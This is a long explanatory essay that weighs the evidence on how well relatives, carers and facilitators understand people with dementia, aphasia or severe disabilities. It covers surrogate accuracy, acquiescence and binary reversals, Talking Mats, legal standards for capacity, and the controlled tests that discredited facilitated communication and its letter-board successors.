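Relatives who answer for a person without checking rely on their knowledge of that person, and so do the doctors who would rather ask Mary's son about her hip than ask Mary. Medical researchers have measured how accurate this knowledge is, because hospitals routinely ask a relative, called a surrogate, to decide for a patient who can't. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

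Researchers usually test surrogates by asking patients who can still speak for themselves what treatment they would want in an imagined illness, asking each surrogate separately to predict the patient's answers, and counting the matches. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) pooled 16 such studies covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role, or if the two had already discussed what the patient wanted.

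Later work has produced a similar figure. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed research on dementia and cognitive impairment and found a median accuracy of 71%, with about half of the studies between 64% and 75%. Some of those studies date from the 1990s, so the review is only partly new evidence. Results also varied widely, and in one study of 60 pairs, surrogates averaged 39%.

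Even 68% may overstate how well relatives know the person, since a prediction can be right without any such knowledge. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland, asking for their own preferences on three medical decisions and their predictions of their partner's. A stranger who knew only what most people in the survey wanted, and guessed that every time, would have been right about 72% of the time. When partners ventured an answer, they were right about 74% of the time, by calculation from the published averages, which is only roughly two percentage points better. They could also say that they had no idea, so they may have skipped the hardest cases.

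Partners did worse on some matters that depend more on the individual. When asked how important choosing where to die was to their partner, 42% got even the general direction wrong. Yet more than 80% of respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. People who felt surer scored somewhat higher, but many confident people were wrong.

One source of surrogates' errors is projection, in which they predict that the patient wants what they would want themselves. *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments* (Fagerlin and colleagues, 2001) reported two studies in which surrogates' own preferences explained more of the variation in their predictions than the patients' actual preferences did. Projection works well enough when a couple agree but fails when they differ, which is when a patient most needs the surrogate to know what the patient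 wants. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside.

Surrogates may also picture the illness differently from the patient. Clayton and colleagues list a trial of 14 pairs in which all of the surrogates who saw a video of someone with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who heard only a description. The trial was too small for the size of that gap to mean much, but showing surrogates a video is a sensible idea.

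The evidence conflicts on whether talking beforehand helps surrogates predict what a person would want. Clayton and colleagues cite five articles in which planning or discussion was associated with better predictions, contrary to the 2006 review. But in the largest study they list, with 2,750 couples, discussion made surrogates less likely to be unsure but no less likely to be wrong. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* similarly found that couples who had talked were more confident in their decisions, and it warns that talking might not reduce errors. Confidence spares a grieving spouse some distress, but it could also lead someone interpreting a living person to see no reason to ask them what they mean.

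### What knowing someone is good for

Predicting a preference is a different task from interpreting an utterance. The surrogates in these studies heard nothing from the patient about the scenario, and the patient could not correct a wrong prediction. Chil's wife could use his tone, his rocking hand, his frustration and, most importantly, his "no". The 68% figure therefore measures something like prior expectation alone, before the person has said or done anything. It also concerns unfamiliar choices about dying. A wife who has made her husband's breakfast for forty years can probably predict what he wants for breakfast much more accurately.

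The research undercuts the claim that the people who know someone best simply know what that person means. Researchers could test this directly with film clips, as Carragher and colleagues did, by having each person with aphasia convey a clip once to a spouse and once to a stranger. Spouses would probably do better on average, but they might also invent more.

Relatives' knowledge is more useful for coming up with guesses than for deciding between them. Chil's wife thought of an English muffin, but only he could confirm that it was right.

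## Asking people with dementia what they mean

Chil's family could rely on his "no" to rule out wrong guesses. Many people with dementia can't reject a wrong guess as reliably, because they may have forgotten what they wanted or may agree out of politeness. Their carers can't tell such a "yes" from one that confirms a correct guess.

Suppose a care home resident, Elsie, stops at the dining room door at lunchtime and says "not there". Her carer can't tell whether she wants to eat in her own room or at a different table. The carer asks if she wants to eat in her room, Elsie says yes, and her lunch arrives on a tray.

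### Saying yes when in doubt

Much of what psychologists know about acquiescence comes from people with intellectual disabilities. In the early 1980s, American researchers asked them pairs of opposite questions and found that many said yes to both. *Questioning the answer* (2010), a paper on how people question young adults with intellectual disabilities, sums up the habit as "if in doubt, say yes". It also describes a critique by Rapley and Antaki, who studied such interviews closely and argued that the result may depend as much on how the interviewer asks as on who is answering. For example, an interviewer who repeats a question may seem to hint that the first answer was wrong. If the critics are right, better questioning should reduce acquiescence, and carers shouldn't dismiss everything a person agrees to.

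The evidence on dementia is thinner. Kutschar, Weichbold and Osterbrink (2019), in *Effects of age and cognitive function on data quality of standardized surveys*, analysed a survey of 659 nursing home residents and noted that very little is known about how older people with cognitive impairment answer survey questions. They counted unanswered questions, which can't show how often residents said yes without meaning it. Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues (2022), in *Quality of Survey Responses at Older Ages Predicts Cognitive Decline*, cite earlier research linking lower cognitive ability in old age with acquiescence, or agreeing with statements regardless of their content. They used acquiescence as one of five signs of poor-quality answers in their own data on 9,288 Americans aged 65 and over, and found that people who gave poorer-quality answers had faster cognitive decline over the next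 ten years. But all the participants had completed a long questionnaire by themselves.

*Verbal Encoding Deficits Impact Recognition Memory in Atypical “Non-Amnestic” Alzheimer’s Disease* found that people with the usual, memory-led form of Alzheimer's tended to say yes when asked in a memory test whether they had seen a word before. They wrongly accepted new words more often than they wrongly rejected old ones. A person who can't remember what she wanted might also say yes by default when asked if she'd like lunch in her room, although recognising a word and stating a preference are different tasks.

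Research on aphasia shows how easily the problem could arise, but not how often it does. *Challenges and Strategies in Interviewing People With Acquired Brain Injury* (2026) describes interviewers proposing words to patients who couldn't find them. One patient made a rubbing movement, the interviewer asked "Yes, you rub?", and the patient said yes. The gesture came before the question, so it supported the interviewer's interpretation. If the interviewer had guessed without a gesture, the patient's "yes" would look the same in a transcript.

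A tendency to say yes to every question can be a problem as soon as researchers ask for consent. In the study of picture cards in dementia care reported in *Communication and dementia* (Murphy, Gray and Cox, 2007), each participant had to answer yes to seven questions on a consent form, including whether they understood that they could stop at any time. Someone with this tendency would pass whether or not they understood the questions. A relative or paid carer also watched the consent visit, and the researcher ended an interview if the person seemed unwilling to go on.

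### What a second question is worth

Suppose Elsie's carer thinks it 50% likely that she wants her room. Suppose also that Elsie says yes to 95% of right guesses and 60% of wrong ones. These rates are invented, since nobody has established them for people with dementia.

If Elsie wanted her room at 100 lunches and the dining room at another 100, and the carer asked each time whether she wanted her room, Elsie would say yes at 95 of the first hundred and 60 of the second. Only 95 of those 155 yeses, or 61%, would be correct. The carer could have been right 50% of the time by guessing, so she learns very little from a yes.

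She could then ask the reverse question, "Would you like to eat in the dining room?" When Elsie wants her room, this is a wrong guess, so she says no 40% of the time. When she wants the dining room, she says no only 5% of the time. She therefore answers yes and then no at 38 of the first hundred lunches (0.95 × 0.40) and 3 of the second hundred (0.60 × 0.05). She wants her room at 38 of those 41 lunches, so a yes followed by a no makes it 93% likely that she wants her room.

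| What the carer asks, and what Elsie says | Chance that she wants her room | How often she says this when she does want her room |
|---|---|---|
| Room? Yes | 61% | 95% |
| Room? Yes. Dining room? No | 93% | 38% |
| Room? Yes. Dining room? Yes | 50% | 57% |
| Dining room? No (the only question) | 89% | 40% |

When the carer guesses right, Elsie gives a consistent pair of answers only 38% of the time. More often Elsie says yes to both questions, and the carer still doesn't know whether her guess was right. A carer who insisted on a consistent pair would leave most of Elsie's real wishes unconfirmed, and if she treated those as no wish at all, she would be under-interpreting.

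The last row shows how the carer could ask just one question. Elsie rarely says no by default, so her "no" is much stronger evidence than her "yes". If the carer suspects that Elsie wants her room, she can ask only about the dining room. A no makes it 89% likely that Elsie wants her room, which is nearly as good as asking both questions. The carer should word the question positively, though. If she asks "You don't want the dining room, do you?", neither of them may be sure what a yes means.

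The 93% also holds only if Elsie's second answer doesn't depend on her first. If she tends to stick to her last answer, she may say no to the second question because she said yes to the first. Suppose this makes her 25 percentage points more likely to say no to it, whichever room she wants. The 93% for a consistent pair then falls to 77%. She might instead take the second question as a correction and say yes again to be agreeable, which would leave the carer with even more double yeses.

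### When yes means no

Some people say yes when they mean no, without any wish to agree. Neurologists call this mistake, choosing the wrong one of two opposites, a *binary reversal*. In *Binary reversals*, Mulroy, Core and colleagues (2023) asked the carers of 83 patients with progressive aphasia or frontotemporal dementia whether the patients had made such mistakes since the illness began.

This mistake had happened in all 21 patients with nonfluent progressive aphasia, which makes speech effortful or ungrammatical. It had also happened in 7 of the 13 with the logopenic form, which mainly affects finding words and repeating sentences, and in 12 of the 27 with frontotemporal dementia that mainly changes behaviour. Only 2 of the 22 with the semantic form, in which people lose the meanings of words, had made it. People also mixed up pairs such as left and right or hot and cold. The survey didn't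 record how often the mistake happened, and patients frequently corrected themselves, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that people with nonfluent aphasia usually give wrong answers.

Asking the reverse question protects against some of these errors. Suppose a man reverses one answer in five, and the carer again starts with a guess that is 50% likely to be right. One yes raises that to 80%. If the reversals are independent, a yes followed by a no to the opposite question raises it to 94%. But if each reversal lasts through both questions, his two answers will agree even when both are wrong, so the second answer adds no information and the likelihood stays at 80%.

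Gestures can help, and relatives sometimes invent good ones. In *‘Like going into a chocolate shop, blindfolded’*, an interview study of what people with progressive aphasia want from therapy, one conversation partner asks for one thumb up to show that the person has heard and the other to show that they have understood. A single "yes" wouldn't distinguish the two. But Mulroy and colleagues found that reversals could affect thumbs and nods too. It may be safer to have the person point at the actual tray or table, where there is no pair of opposites to confuse.

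### The cost of checking everything

At Elsie's rates, checking twenty guesses both ways would take forty questions and settle only about eight of the guesses. She would presumably be exhausted long before the end, and her answers would get worse as she went on. A carer does better to save the double check for decisions that matter, such as an operation or a move to another home. For lunch, the carer can bring the tray and see whether Elsie eats or heads back to the dining room.

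An either/or question such as "your room or the dining room?" avoids acquiescence, as does a written list of choices. But Murphy and colleagues note that people with late-stage dementia may often repeat what others have said to them, and someone who repeats the last thing she heard will seem to choose the dining room. The carer can swap the order and ask again, though this gives the person another question to answer.

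Choosing among pictures may be easier still. Psychologists who interviewed children and adults with intellectual disabilities got responses most reliably from yes/no questions and choices among pictures, followed by either/or questions, and then by spoken multiple choice and open questions. This evidence again comes from people with a condition other than dementia, and it concerns whether people respond, not whether their answers are true. But it suggests that pictures can make a question easier to answer without encouraging people to say yes.

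### Talking Mats

The best-known picture method in dementia care is Talking Mats, developed at the University of Stirling. The interviewer hands the person a card showing an activity, such as reading or walking, and asks how they feel about it. The person puts the card on a textured mat under one of three faces, labelled happy, not sure and unhappy. At the end, the interviewer goes back over the placements to check that they are right, then photographs the mat.

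Murphy and colleagues tested the method with 31 people with dementia in central Scotland and published the work as a journal article in 2010. Each person discussed activities, people, surroundings and themselves in three ways. In ordinary conversation, the researcher just asked about each topic. In structured conversation, she went through a list of options aloud, and with Talking Mats she went through the same options on cards. Half the participants used the mats first.

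Three raters then watched the videos and scored four things from 0 to 4: how well the person understood, how engaged they were, whether they kept to the subject, and how well the researcher understood them. A total of 12 out of 16 counted as effective communication.

| Stage, as judged by care staff | People | Talking Mats | Both kinds of conversation | People who largely directed the cards themselves |
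|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | Effective | Effective | 10 |
| Moderate | 11 | Effective (average 14.5) | Not effective | 6 |
| Late | 10 | Not effective (average 10.5) | Lower still | 1 |

People at every stage also repeated themselves less with the mats. The benefit in the moderate group is believable, because a card keeps the subject in view after the interviewer has finished asking the question. It also gives both people something to look at during a long silence, so the interviewer is less tempted to fill it. Some participants used the cards precisely. One man tucked "religion" partly under the unhappy face to show how much he deplored it.

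The scores are less convincing as evidence that the researcher understood people correctly. The raters judged this from the video, with no independent record of what the person thought. They could see which method was in use, and one of them had conducted the interviews. They initially agreed on just 54% of scores. Agreement rose to 92% after they explained their reasons to one another, but this may mostly be because they persuaded each other.

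A bigger difficulty is that only one of the ten people in the late-stage group showed any real sign of directing where the cards went. For the others, the researcher mostly decided from their words, expressions and gestures, then asked them to confirm the result. If they were inclined to agree, the confirmation proved little. Murphy and colleagues took the frequent use of "not sure" as a sign that people in late-stage dementia can still hold nuanced opinions. Some probably can, but when the researcher places the cards, a card under "not sure" may only reflect her own uncertainty.

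The researchers did compare each person's answers about activities with one outside source, staff reports of what the person liked doing. Answers given with the mats matched the staff reports more often than answers given in structured conversation did, but Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had checked whether the staff were right. On her first visit, the researcher had also asked somebody who knew the person, usually a member of staff, what the person enjoyed. She therefore had an expectation in mind when she later interpreted a vague gesture and chose where to put the card. That might account for some of the agreement, especially in the late-stage group.

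Pictures can mislead as well. During the pilot, a woman who enjoyed trips with her support worker refused to put the "trips" card under the happy face because she thought the road in the drawing was a snake. An interviewer who didn't ask why would have recorded that she disliked outings. The mats were also tiring. All 31 people finished the ordinary conversation, but six didn't finish all four topics in one session with the mats.

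### Later evidence on picture methods

*Methods and approaches to facilitate inclusion of the views, perspectives and preferences* (Collins, Martyr and colleagues, 2023) reviewed seven studies of communication tools for people with moderate to severe dementia. The studies included only 177 people with dementia in total, and none had a representative sample. The review found no clear reason to recommend one tool over the others.

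In one of the studies, people with advanced dementia in residential care voted on colours, as did the staff. The residents' favourite was blue, which got 10 votes from them and 1 from the staff. The staff's favourite was mauve, which got 8.5 votes from them and 3.75 from the residents, and it won when the organisers combined the tallies. Collins and colleagues rated the study as poor quality, and some residents may have picked a colour without caring much about it. Still, the residents evidently weren't just following the staff, and asking only the staff would have given the wrong answer about which colour the residents preferred.

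Bångsbo, Dunér and Olsson published the first randomised trial of Talking Mats in April 2026, *Talking Mats and self-perceived involvement for service recipients with dementia*. They assigned 101 home care clients in Sweden either to Talking Mats or to the usual kind of conversation about their care. After talking with a care manager, clients rated how involved they felt on a four-point scale. The average was 3.82 with the mats and 3.62 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Satisfaction was no better with the mats either.

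This doesn't show that the mats are useless, because scores were already close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement. The same staff also conducted both kinds of conversation, so their training may have helped the comparison group. About a quarter of participants gave no usable answers after the first conversation, and about a third after the second. People with more severe dementia reported feeling more involved. The researchers suggest that this fits with the mats being useful in more advanced dementia, but the same pattern would appear if people gave the agreeable answer more often as their dementia worsened.

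A trial could test whether the mats help staff understand people by comparing what people put on the mat with what they do afterwards. If a woman puts music under the happy face, somebody could watch whether she stays in the room when it's playing. Murphy and colleagues considered observing people's daily activities but didn't have time in their seven months of fieldwork.

### Asking again another day

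Asking the same question later shows whether a preference lasts. In 2001, American researchers did this with people who had mild to moderate cognitive impairment (scores of 13 to 26 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a common test of memory, attention and language). The participants gave consistent answers about their preferences, choices and part in everyday decisions, and answered questions about their own background accurately.

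This is good evidence against assuming that a diagnosis of dementia makes someone's stated wishes worthless. But consistency is a limited test, because a person who says yes to everything is perfectly consistent. Participants' accurate answers about their background show that they weren't answering at random. Those answers are weaker evidence that their stated wishes are reliable, because people may still remember where they were born when they can't remember what they wanted that morning.

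Results like these also depend on who can finish the interview. In another American study, researchers asked 47 patients with an average score of 24 on the same test to rate 18 descriptions of health. Their ratings were consistent over time, but only 44% of those with moderate impairment completed them all, compared with 82% of the rest. Collins and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked 21 women with severe dementia about their preferences twice, a week apart, once with captioned photographs and once without. The photographs did not affect how consistent the women were.

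A changed answer doesn't prove that the person is confused. Elsie may want to eat lunch in her room on Monday because the dining room is noisy, and want company on Tuesday. For lunch, the carer can follow her latest answer. For a decision that is hard to undo, such as selling a house, the carer would want to hear the same wish on several days, in answer to differently worded questions.

### Two legal standards

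The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, starts from the presumption that adults can make their own decisions. Nobody may treat a person as unable to make a decision unless "all practicable steps" to help them do so have failed. The person needs to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up, and communicate the decision in any way they can. Remembering the information only briefly doesn't by itself mean they are unable to decide.

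In practice, this means explaining things simply, using pictures, and choosing a time of day when the person is alert. Asking forty questions about lunch would not be practicable. But the Act doesn't specify how the helper should check that they have understood the answer, so a carer could take every step to help Elsie decide and still misread her "yes". If she can't make the decision even with help, someone else makes it in her best interests, after considering her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values.

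The United Nations committee for the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants to go further. Its General Comment No. 1 (2014), which is non-binding guidance, says that countries should replace best-interests decisions for adults. If serious efforts fail to establish what somebody wants, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". Suppose Elsie has always said that she would rather risk a fall at home than live in a care home. A best-interests decision could take that into account and still keep her in care for her safety. Under the committee's standard, others would decide based on what she would want, and would probably send her home with as much support as possible.

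The main objection is that somebody else still does the interpreting. When the evidence doesn't settle what Elsie wants, the interpreter has to guess, and the guess is recorded as her will. A best-interests decision is at least openly the decision of the person who made it, so her family know whom to challenge. Defenders of the committee's standard can reply that the best-interests standard also depends on guessing what people want, and lets others overrule them even when the guess is right.

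The reply is a good reason to give a person's known wishes more weight, but it doesn't answer the objection when those wishes are unclear. Relatives would often do the interpreting, and they are not especially good at predicting what a person would choose. Under either standard, Elsie's carers could at least write down what she said and did separately from what they took it to mean. A note such as "Said 'not there' at the dining room door; we think she wanted her room" lets the next carer question the interpretation, whereas "Elsie prefers to eat alone" leaves out the evidence and could keep her eating alone for months if it's wrong.

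## Facilitated communication and the tests that refuted it

In facilitated communication (FC), a person who speaks little or not at all, usually because of autism or a severe intellectual disability, points to letters on a keyboard or printed board while a helper, called a facilitator, holds their hand, wrist or arm. The facilitator is supposed to steady the arm and pull it back after each letter, leaving the choice of letter to the person. Elsie's carer can write down "not there" because Elsie said it without help. FC rules out that kind of record because the person interpreting the words also helps to produce them.

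### How sincere people came to believe in it

Rosemary Crossley, an Australian teacher, devised FC for people with autism, cerebral palsy and other conditions that hamper communication. Douglas Biklen of Syracuse University brought it to the United States around 1990. People who had never spoken seemed to type sentences, and sometimes lengthy reports. The theory, as Skeptic magazine summarises it, was that many people diagnosed with severe learning difficulties had normal or better intelligence and a movement disorder that stopped them from speaking or using their hands reliably.

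Facilitated communication was a plausible idea. Some people with cerebral palsy understand everything but can't speak, and doctors have underestimated many of them. Holding someone's arm also looks like modest help.

In a 1991 study of 22 users, Biklen and colleagues pointed to unusual typing errors, phonetic spellings, odd phrases, and facts that the facilitator supposedly didn't know as evidence that the users were writing the messages themselves. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, reply that the errors and odd phrases could come from the process of typing this way, which is plausible when two people are moving one finger. They agree that the unknown facts would be important evidence, but nobody had controlled what the facilitators knew. A facilitator who has spent months with a child, read the child's file and talked with the parents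 can't easily list everything she has learned.

Asking the person to confirm a message typed through FC could never expose an error either. The facilitator supported the person's hand for the answer too, so whoever wrote the message also wrote the confirmation. In supported conversation, by contrast, Tom pointed to NO by himself.

### The O.D. Heck experiment

A message-passing test avoids this problem by giving information to the person but not the helper. The best-known example comes from the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, whose staff began using FC in 1991. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on a website that opposes FC, describes how Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz (1993) set out to prove to outsiders that the typing was real. They began "with every expectation" of finding at least some objective evidence.

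The researchers picked the 12 most competent users in the centre's autism programme and nine facilitators who firmly believed in the method. Nine of the 12 users regularly typed full sentences or held extended conversations. The facilitators explained the purpose of the study to the users, and all 12 agreed by facilitated typing. Because nobody had yet established whether the agreement came from the users or the facilitators, the researchers also got permission from parents, guardians or a consent committee.

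Each user looked at pictures of familiar objects and typed what they showed, while a screen controlled what the facilitator could see.

| What the facilitator did | What the facilitator saw | What the pair typed |
|---|---|---|
| Supported the user's arm | Nothing | No clearly correct answers |
| Encouraged the user without touching | Nothing | No clearly correct answers |
| Supported the user's arm | The same picture | Correct names |
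| Supported the user's arm | A different picture | The only correct names were for the facilitator's picture |

Judges unfamiliar with FC found no answer in 180 trials that clearly named the picture shown to the user. This count must exclude trials in which the user and facilitator saw the same picture, because pairs did name those pictures correctly. If the pairs could pass a message even once in 50 attempts on average, and the trials were independent, they would have had only about a 3% chance of failing all 180.

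The trials with different pictures can show who is choosing the words. If the user sees a cup, the facilitator sees a hat and the pair types "hat", the word can only have come from the facilitator. A blank or nonsense answer is less informative, because the user might have been nervous, tired or unable to find the word. According to the abstract, reprinted in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*, the facilitators "were unknowingly determining what was typed".

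The results devastated the facilitators. They had chosen the pictures, knew the users well and wanted the test to succeed, so it is hard to argue that the researchers rigged it against FC. More practice doesn't seem to help either. In another study from the same year, 21 people with autism had 20 hours of FC training, and none showed unexpected literacy when their facilitators couldn't see or hear the questions.

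### Every user in a Finnish city

Defenders of FC could still say that it works for people who haven't been tested. To address this, Saloviita and colleagues tested all 11 pupils who used FC at the only two schools reported to use it regularly in a Finnish city of about 200,000 people. The children had practiced FC for one to three years, and school staff considered six of them intellectually normal or even superior because of what they had typed.

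The researchers also tried to make the test feel ordinary. The school's own speech therapist ran it in familiar rooms, with helpers whom the schools considered their most successful. The test used no screens, so helpers closed their eyes while the therapist showed the child something. The counts below come from the published results, two of which were calculated by subtraction.

| Task | What the helper knew | Correct | Answers that reflected the helper's own cue |
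|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object | The object | 63 of 72 | |
| Name an object | Nothing | 1 of 41 | |
| Name a picture | A different picture | 0 of 34 | 13 |
| Describe a picture | One loosely related word | 0 of 35 | 14 |
| Read a word or phrase | The same word or phrase | 18 of 28 | |
| Read a word or phrase | A different one | 2 of 72 | 35 |
| Write own name | The name, but with eyes closed | 0 of 8 | |

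Altogether, the pairs were right in 81 of 100 trials when the helper knew the answer and could see the keyboard, but in only 3 of 190 when the helper didn't know the answer or couldn't see the keyboard. The three successes aren't impressive. One was "pocketknife", which the helper had seen in an earlier round and the pair had just typed, wrongly, for a ball. In another, the child read "a boy eats" and the pair typed "boy boy yes drives".

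The wrong answers are more revealing. For a picture of a rabbit asleep in a cage, the helpers had only the cue word "sleeps". Four of the eight answers said that somebody, usually a girl, was sleeping, and none mentioned a rabbit or a cage. The pupil who did not resist having his hand guided typed "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night". A psychologist credited this boy with superior intelligence and a photographic memory.

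At the end, while the helpers still had their eyes shut, the therapist turned the paper keyboard face down. Two children turned it back over, and the other seven kept typing on the blank side. Engineers check brain-signal decoders in a similar way with a noise-input test, in which they remove the real signal and see whether the output gets worse.

Saloviita and colleagues acknowledge that a helper might have peeked, since none of them wore eye patches. But peeking would have made FC look better, so it can't explain the failures. After hearing the results, the special school stopped using FC, while the other school kept using it.

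Mostert's reviews in 2001 and 2010 found no support for FC in studies that kept the facilitator from knowing the answer. Studies that reported success had either left the facilitator with access to the answer or inferred authorship from evidence such as the style of the text. *Controlled Studies*, a critics' summary of the experiments, lists a few isolated successes. In one study of eight people, two seemed to pass some messages, although the researchers couldn't rule out other explanations. In another, 2 of 192 responses might have come from the users. Rare exceptions are therefore possible, but these results give no reason to trust a particular message that hasn't been tested.

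Edelson and colleagues (1998) tested the movement disorder theory directly by building a mechanical hand support. If users only need their arm steadied, a machine should be able to do it. All six participants, who had autism, performed above chance with the human facilitator, but none could type with the device.

### Writing without knowing it

Ideomotor movements gave psychologists a starting point for explaining how somebody could type a whole sentence and believe that another person wrote it. These are small, unintended movements caused by thinking of an action. They help to explain Ouija boards. They also explain Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in 1904 that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. His trainer leaned forward when asking a question and straightened up when Hans reached the right number, and he kept denying this after investigators showed him how it worked.

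In *Clever Hands*, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) asked how a helper's knowledge gets into the answers and why the helper credits somebody else with them. To study the first question, they had 64 students answer yes/no questions as randomly as they could. Yes was the right answer half the time, so random answers should have scored 50%. The students scored 54% on hard questions but 82% on easy ones, such as whether a triangle has three sides. In a second experiment, a $50 prize for the most random answers made no difference.

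In the second part, 19 other students each played facilitator to a partner whose fingers rested on top of theirs. The facilitators had to sense from tiny muscle movements which key the partner wanted to press. The partner was secretly working for the researchers and heard none of the questions. The facilitators still got 87% of the easy questions right, and on average they credited the partner with 36% of the influence over the answers. None of them put the partner's influence at zero, the correct figure.

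In a fourth experiment, students' beliefs about FC affected whom they credited. Those who had watched a video promoting FC attributed 41% of the influence to the partner, compared with 24% among those who had watched a debunking. They were also more likely to report feeling a pulse in the partner's finger just before responding. But the videos didn't change how many questions students got right, and students' accuracy was almost unrelated to how much influence they attributed to the partner. A facilitator's sincere feeling that "it isn't me" is therefore very weak evidence about who is typing.

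These students pressed one key at a time, and most of them took the larger share of the credit. Their experience differs considerably from that of a teacher who types a page of text and thinks she contributed none of it. Wegner and colleagues doubt that ideomotor movements, which tend to be small and brief, could produce long messages. They suggest that facilitators type much as they would for themselves, but lose the sense of having done it because another person's hand is moving at the same time and seems a likely source. Months of practice among colleagues who all believe in the method presumably strengthen this effect.

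Janyce Boynton was a facilitator in Maine in 1992, working with Betsy Wheaton, a non-speaking 16-year-old. She told The Daily Orange (*How facilitators control words typed in facilitated communication without realizing*, 2016) that a facilitator comes to feel "you're the only one this person trusts", becomes protective, and begins to wonder about abuse. When accusations of abuse appeared on the keyboard, she took them to be Betsy's words, and her horror made her more protective still.

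Facilitators' prior expectations also played a role. McGill University explains that trainers told facilitators to expect physical and sexual abuse among some of their clients. If a girl then becomes aggressive, perhaps because she is ill or hasn't slept, her facilitator already has an explanation in mind, and almost nothing comes from the girl to contradict it.

### Accusations and consent

The authorities removed Betsy from her home, and prosecutors charged her parents with sexual assault. According to the psychology newsletter Let's Talk Neurosense, a judge ordered controlled tests of the typing, and they showed that the accusations had come from Boynton. She accepted the result, gave up the method and now campaigns against it.

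Other families went through the same thing. In a case that Calculator and Hatch studied in 1995, a father had to leave home for six months after two facilitators typed accusations with his son. The boy's answers were 100% correct when the facilitators knew what he had been shown, but his accuracy depended on that knowledge. Also in 1995, Siegel tested two young people whom the authorities had taken from their homes. Their answers were essentially random, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

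FC can also produce false messages of consent. In 2015, a New Jersey jury convicted Anna Stubblefield, a philosophy professor, of sexually assaulting a disabled man who didn't speak. She maintained that he had consented through FC. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2017, and in 2018 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, aggravated criminal sexual contact.

FC also does less obvious harm by displacing what people can communicate on their own. One Finnish girl typed nonsense about a picture when her helper held her hand, then wrote by herself that the teddy was eating honey, with a missing space as her only error. In a 1996 case study, a person with moderate developmental delays conveyed no messages through FC but described things with 100% accuracy by handing over picture cards. While a facilitator is producing fluent paragraphs, others have little reason to try methods like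 these cards.

### The man who named the car keys

Facilitated communication was also used with Rom Houben, an adult whose impairment came from a brain injury. A car crash in Belgium in 1983 left him apparently in a vegetative state, awake but with no sign of awareness. More than twenty years later, Steven Laureys, a neurologist at the University of Liège, found signs of consciousness in scans of his brain. By November 2009, Houben was giving interviews and supposedly writing a book with a facilitator's help. He was quoted as calling the discovery of his true condition "my second birth".

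Laureys had tested the typing. He told American radio that he had shown Houben his car keys, and that the first word Houben communicated to him was "key". He also told *The Times* that he had shown Houben objects when they were alone, which would have been a proper message-passing test. But Laureys later said in KPBS's *Story Of Book-Writing Coma Patient Debunked* that the facilitator might have been in the room and seen the keys, in which case the test could not show who was typing.

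Respectful Insolence's *Update on the case of coma man Rom Houben* (2010) describes the stricter test, done early in 2010. While the facilitator was out of the room, Laureys's team showed Houben objects or told him words, 15 in all, then brought her back to help him type the answers. He got none right, according to a University of Waikato blog. The items he missed included an apple. Der Spiegel's *Rettung für die Verschütteten* (2010) reported that he probably lacked the strength and control in his right arm to reach the letters, and admitted that the answers the magazine had attributed to him a few months earlier weren't his.

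Boudry, Termote and Betz, writing in Skeptical Inquirer, describe separate trials that Belgian sceptics ran that February with a facilitator who had trained several of Houben's helpers. Her experience matters because the test described above used a new facilitator, and a defender might say that the pair needed more practice. Ordinary conversation flowed easily before and after the separate trials, and failed only when the experienced facilitator didn't know the answer. When the sceptics hid the keyboard from her halfway through a reply, the typing turned to gibberish and soon stopped.

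Laureys had tried for a long time to repeat his test with the original facilitator. Each time, the typed reply was that Houben didn't want to do it, or "You don't trust me". A doctor should respect that refusal if it came from Houben, but the facilitator may have written it herself, unknowingly avoiding the only test that could have shown she was the author. Asking through the keyboard couldn't settle the question, because she might have been writing that answer too.

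Laureys's team had tested three patients, and one of them passed. Laureys maintained that FC worked for that patient but wouldn't give the details at the time, so little can be concluded from the result. Houben may still be conscious. ABC News' *Words of Man Thought to be 'Vegetable' Were False* reported that his brain scans continued to suggest that the original diagnosis was wrong. If so, he was under-interpreted for two decades and then had to listen while somebody else gave interviews in his name.

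### Letter boards in 2026

The methods now attracting most interest are the rapid prompting method and Spelling to Communicate. The helper, often a parent, holds up a letter board and encourages the person to point, without touching them. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* reports that critics count more than 100 clinics and schools teaching these methods. In January 2026, the US health secretary appointed several advocates of the methods to the federal committee that coordinates autism research. In April, a novel credited to Woody Brown, an autistic man who spells with his mother's help, became a bestseller.

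Taking the hand away removes one route for influence, but the helper can still tilt the board, give a verbal prompt or decide which touch counts as a letter. The horse Clever Hans responded to his questioners' cues without being touched. In Wegner and colleagues' last experiment, some students sat apart from the silent partner and tried to empathise. They got 94% of the easy questions right and attributed 32% of the influence on their answers to the partner, only a little less than students who were touching the partner's fingers did.

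In *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (July 2026), Schlosser, Howard and colleagues looked for studies that could show who writes the messages. They found 5,856 that mentioned these methods, but none qualified. Nobody has published such a test, even though the methods have been sold and taught for years. This doesn't show that letter boards fail, but Schlosser and colleagues advise against using the methods until someone publishes one. That seems right for anything that depends on the typed words, such as a medical decision.

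Researchers have once come close to publishing a message-passing study of one of these methods. A journal was due to publish it in 2018, but the mother who had acted as facilitator withdrew her consent because she felt her identity was no longer protected. The abstract reported no authentic communication. The study covered only one mother and son, so it wouldn't have settled much.

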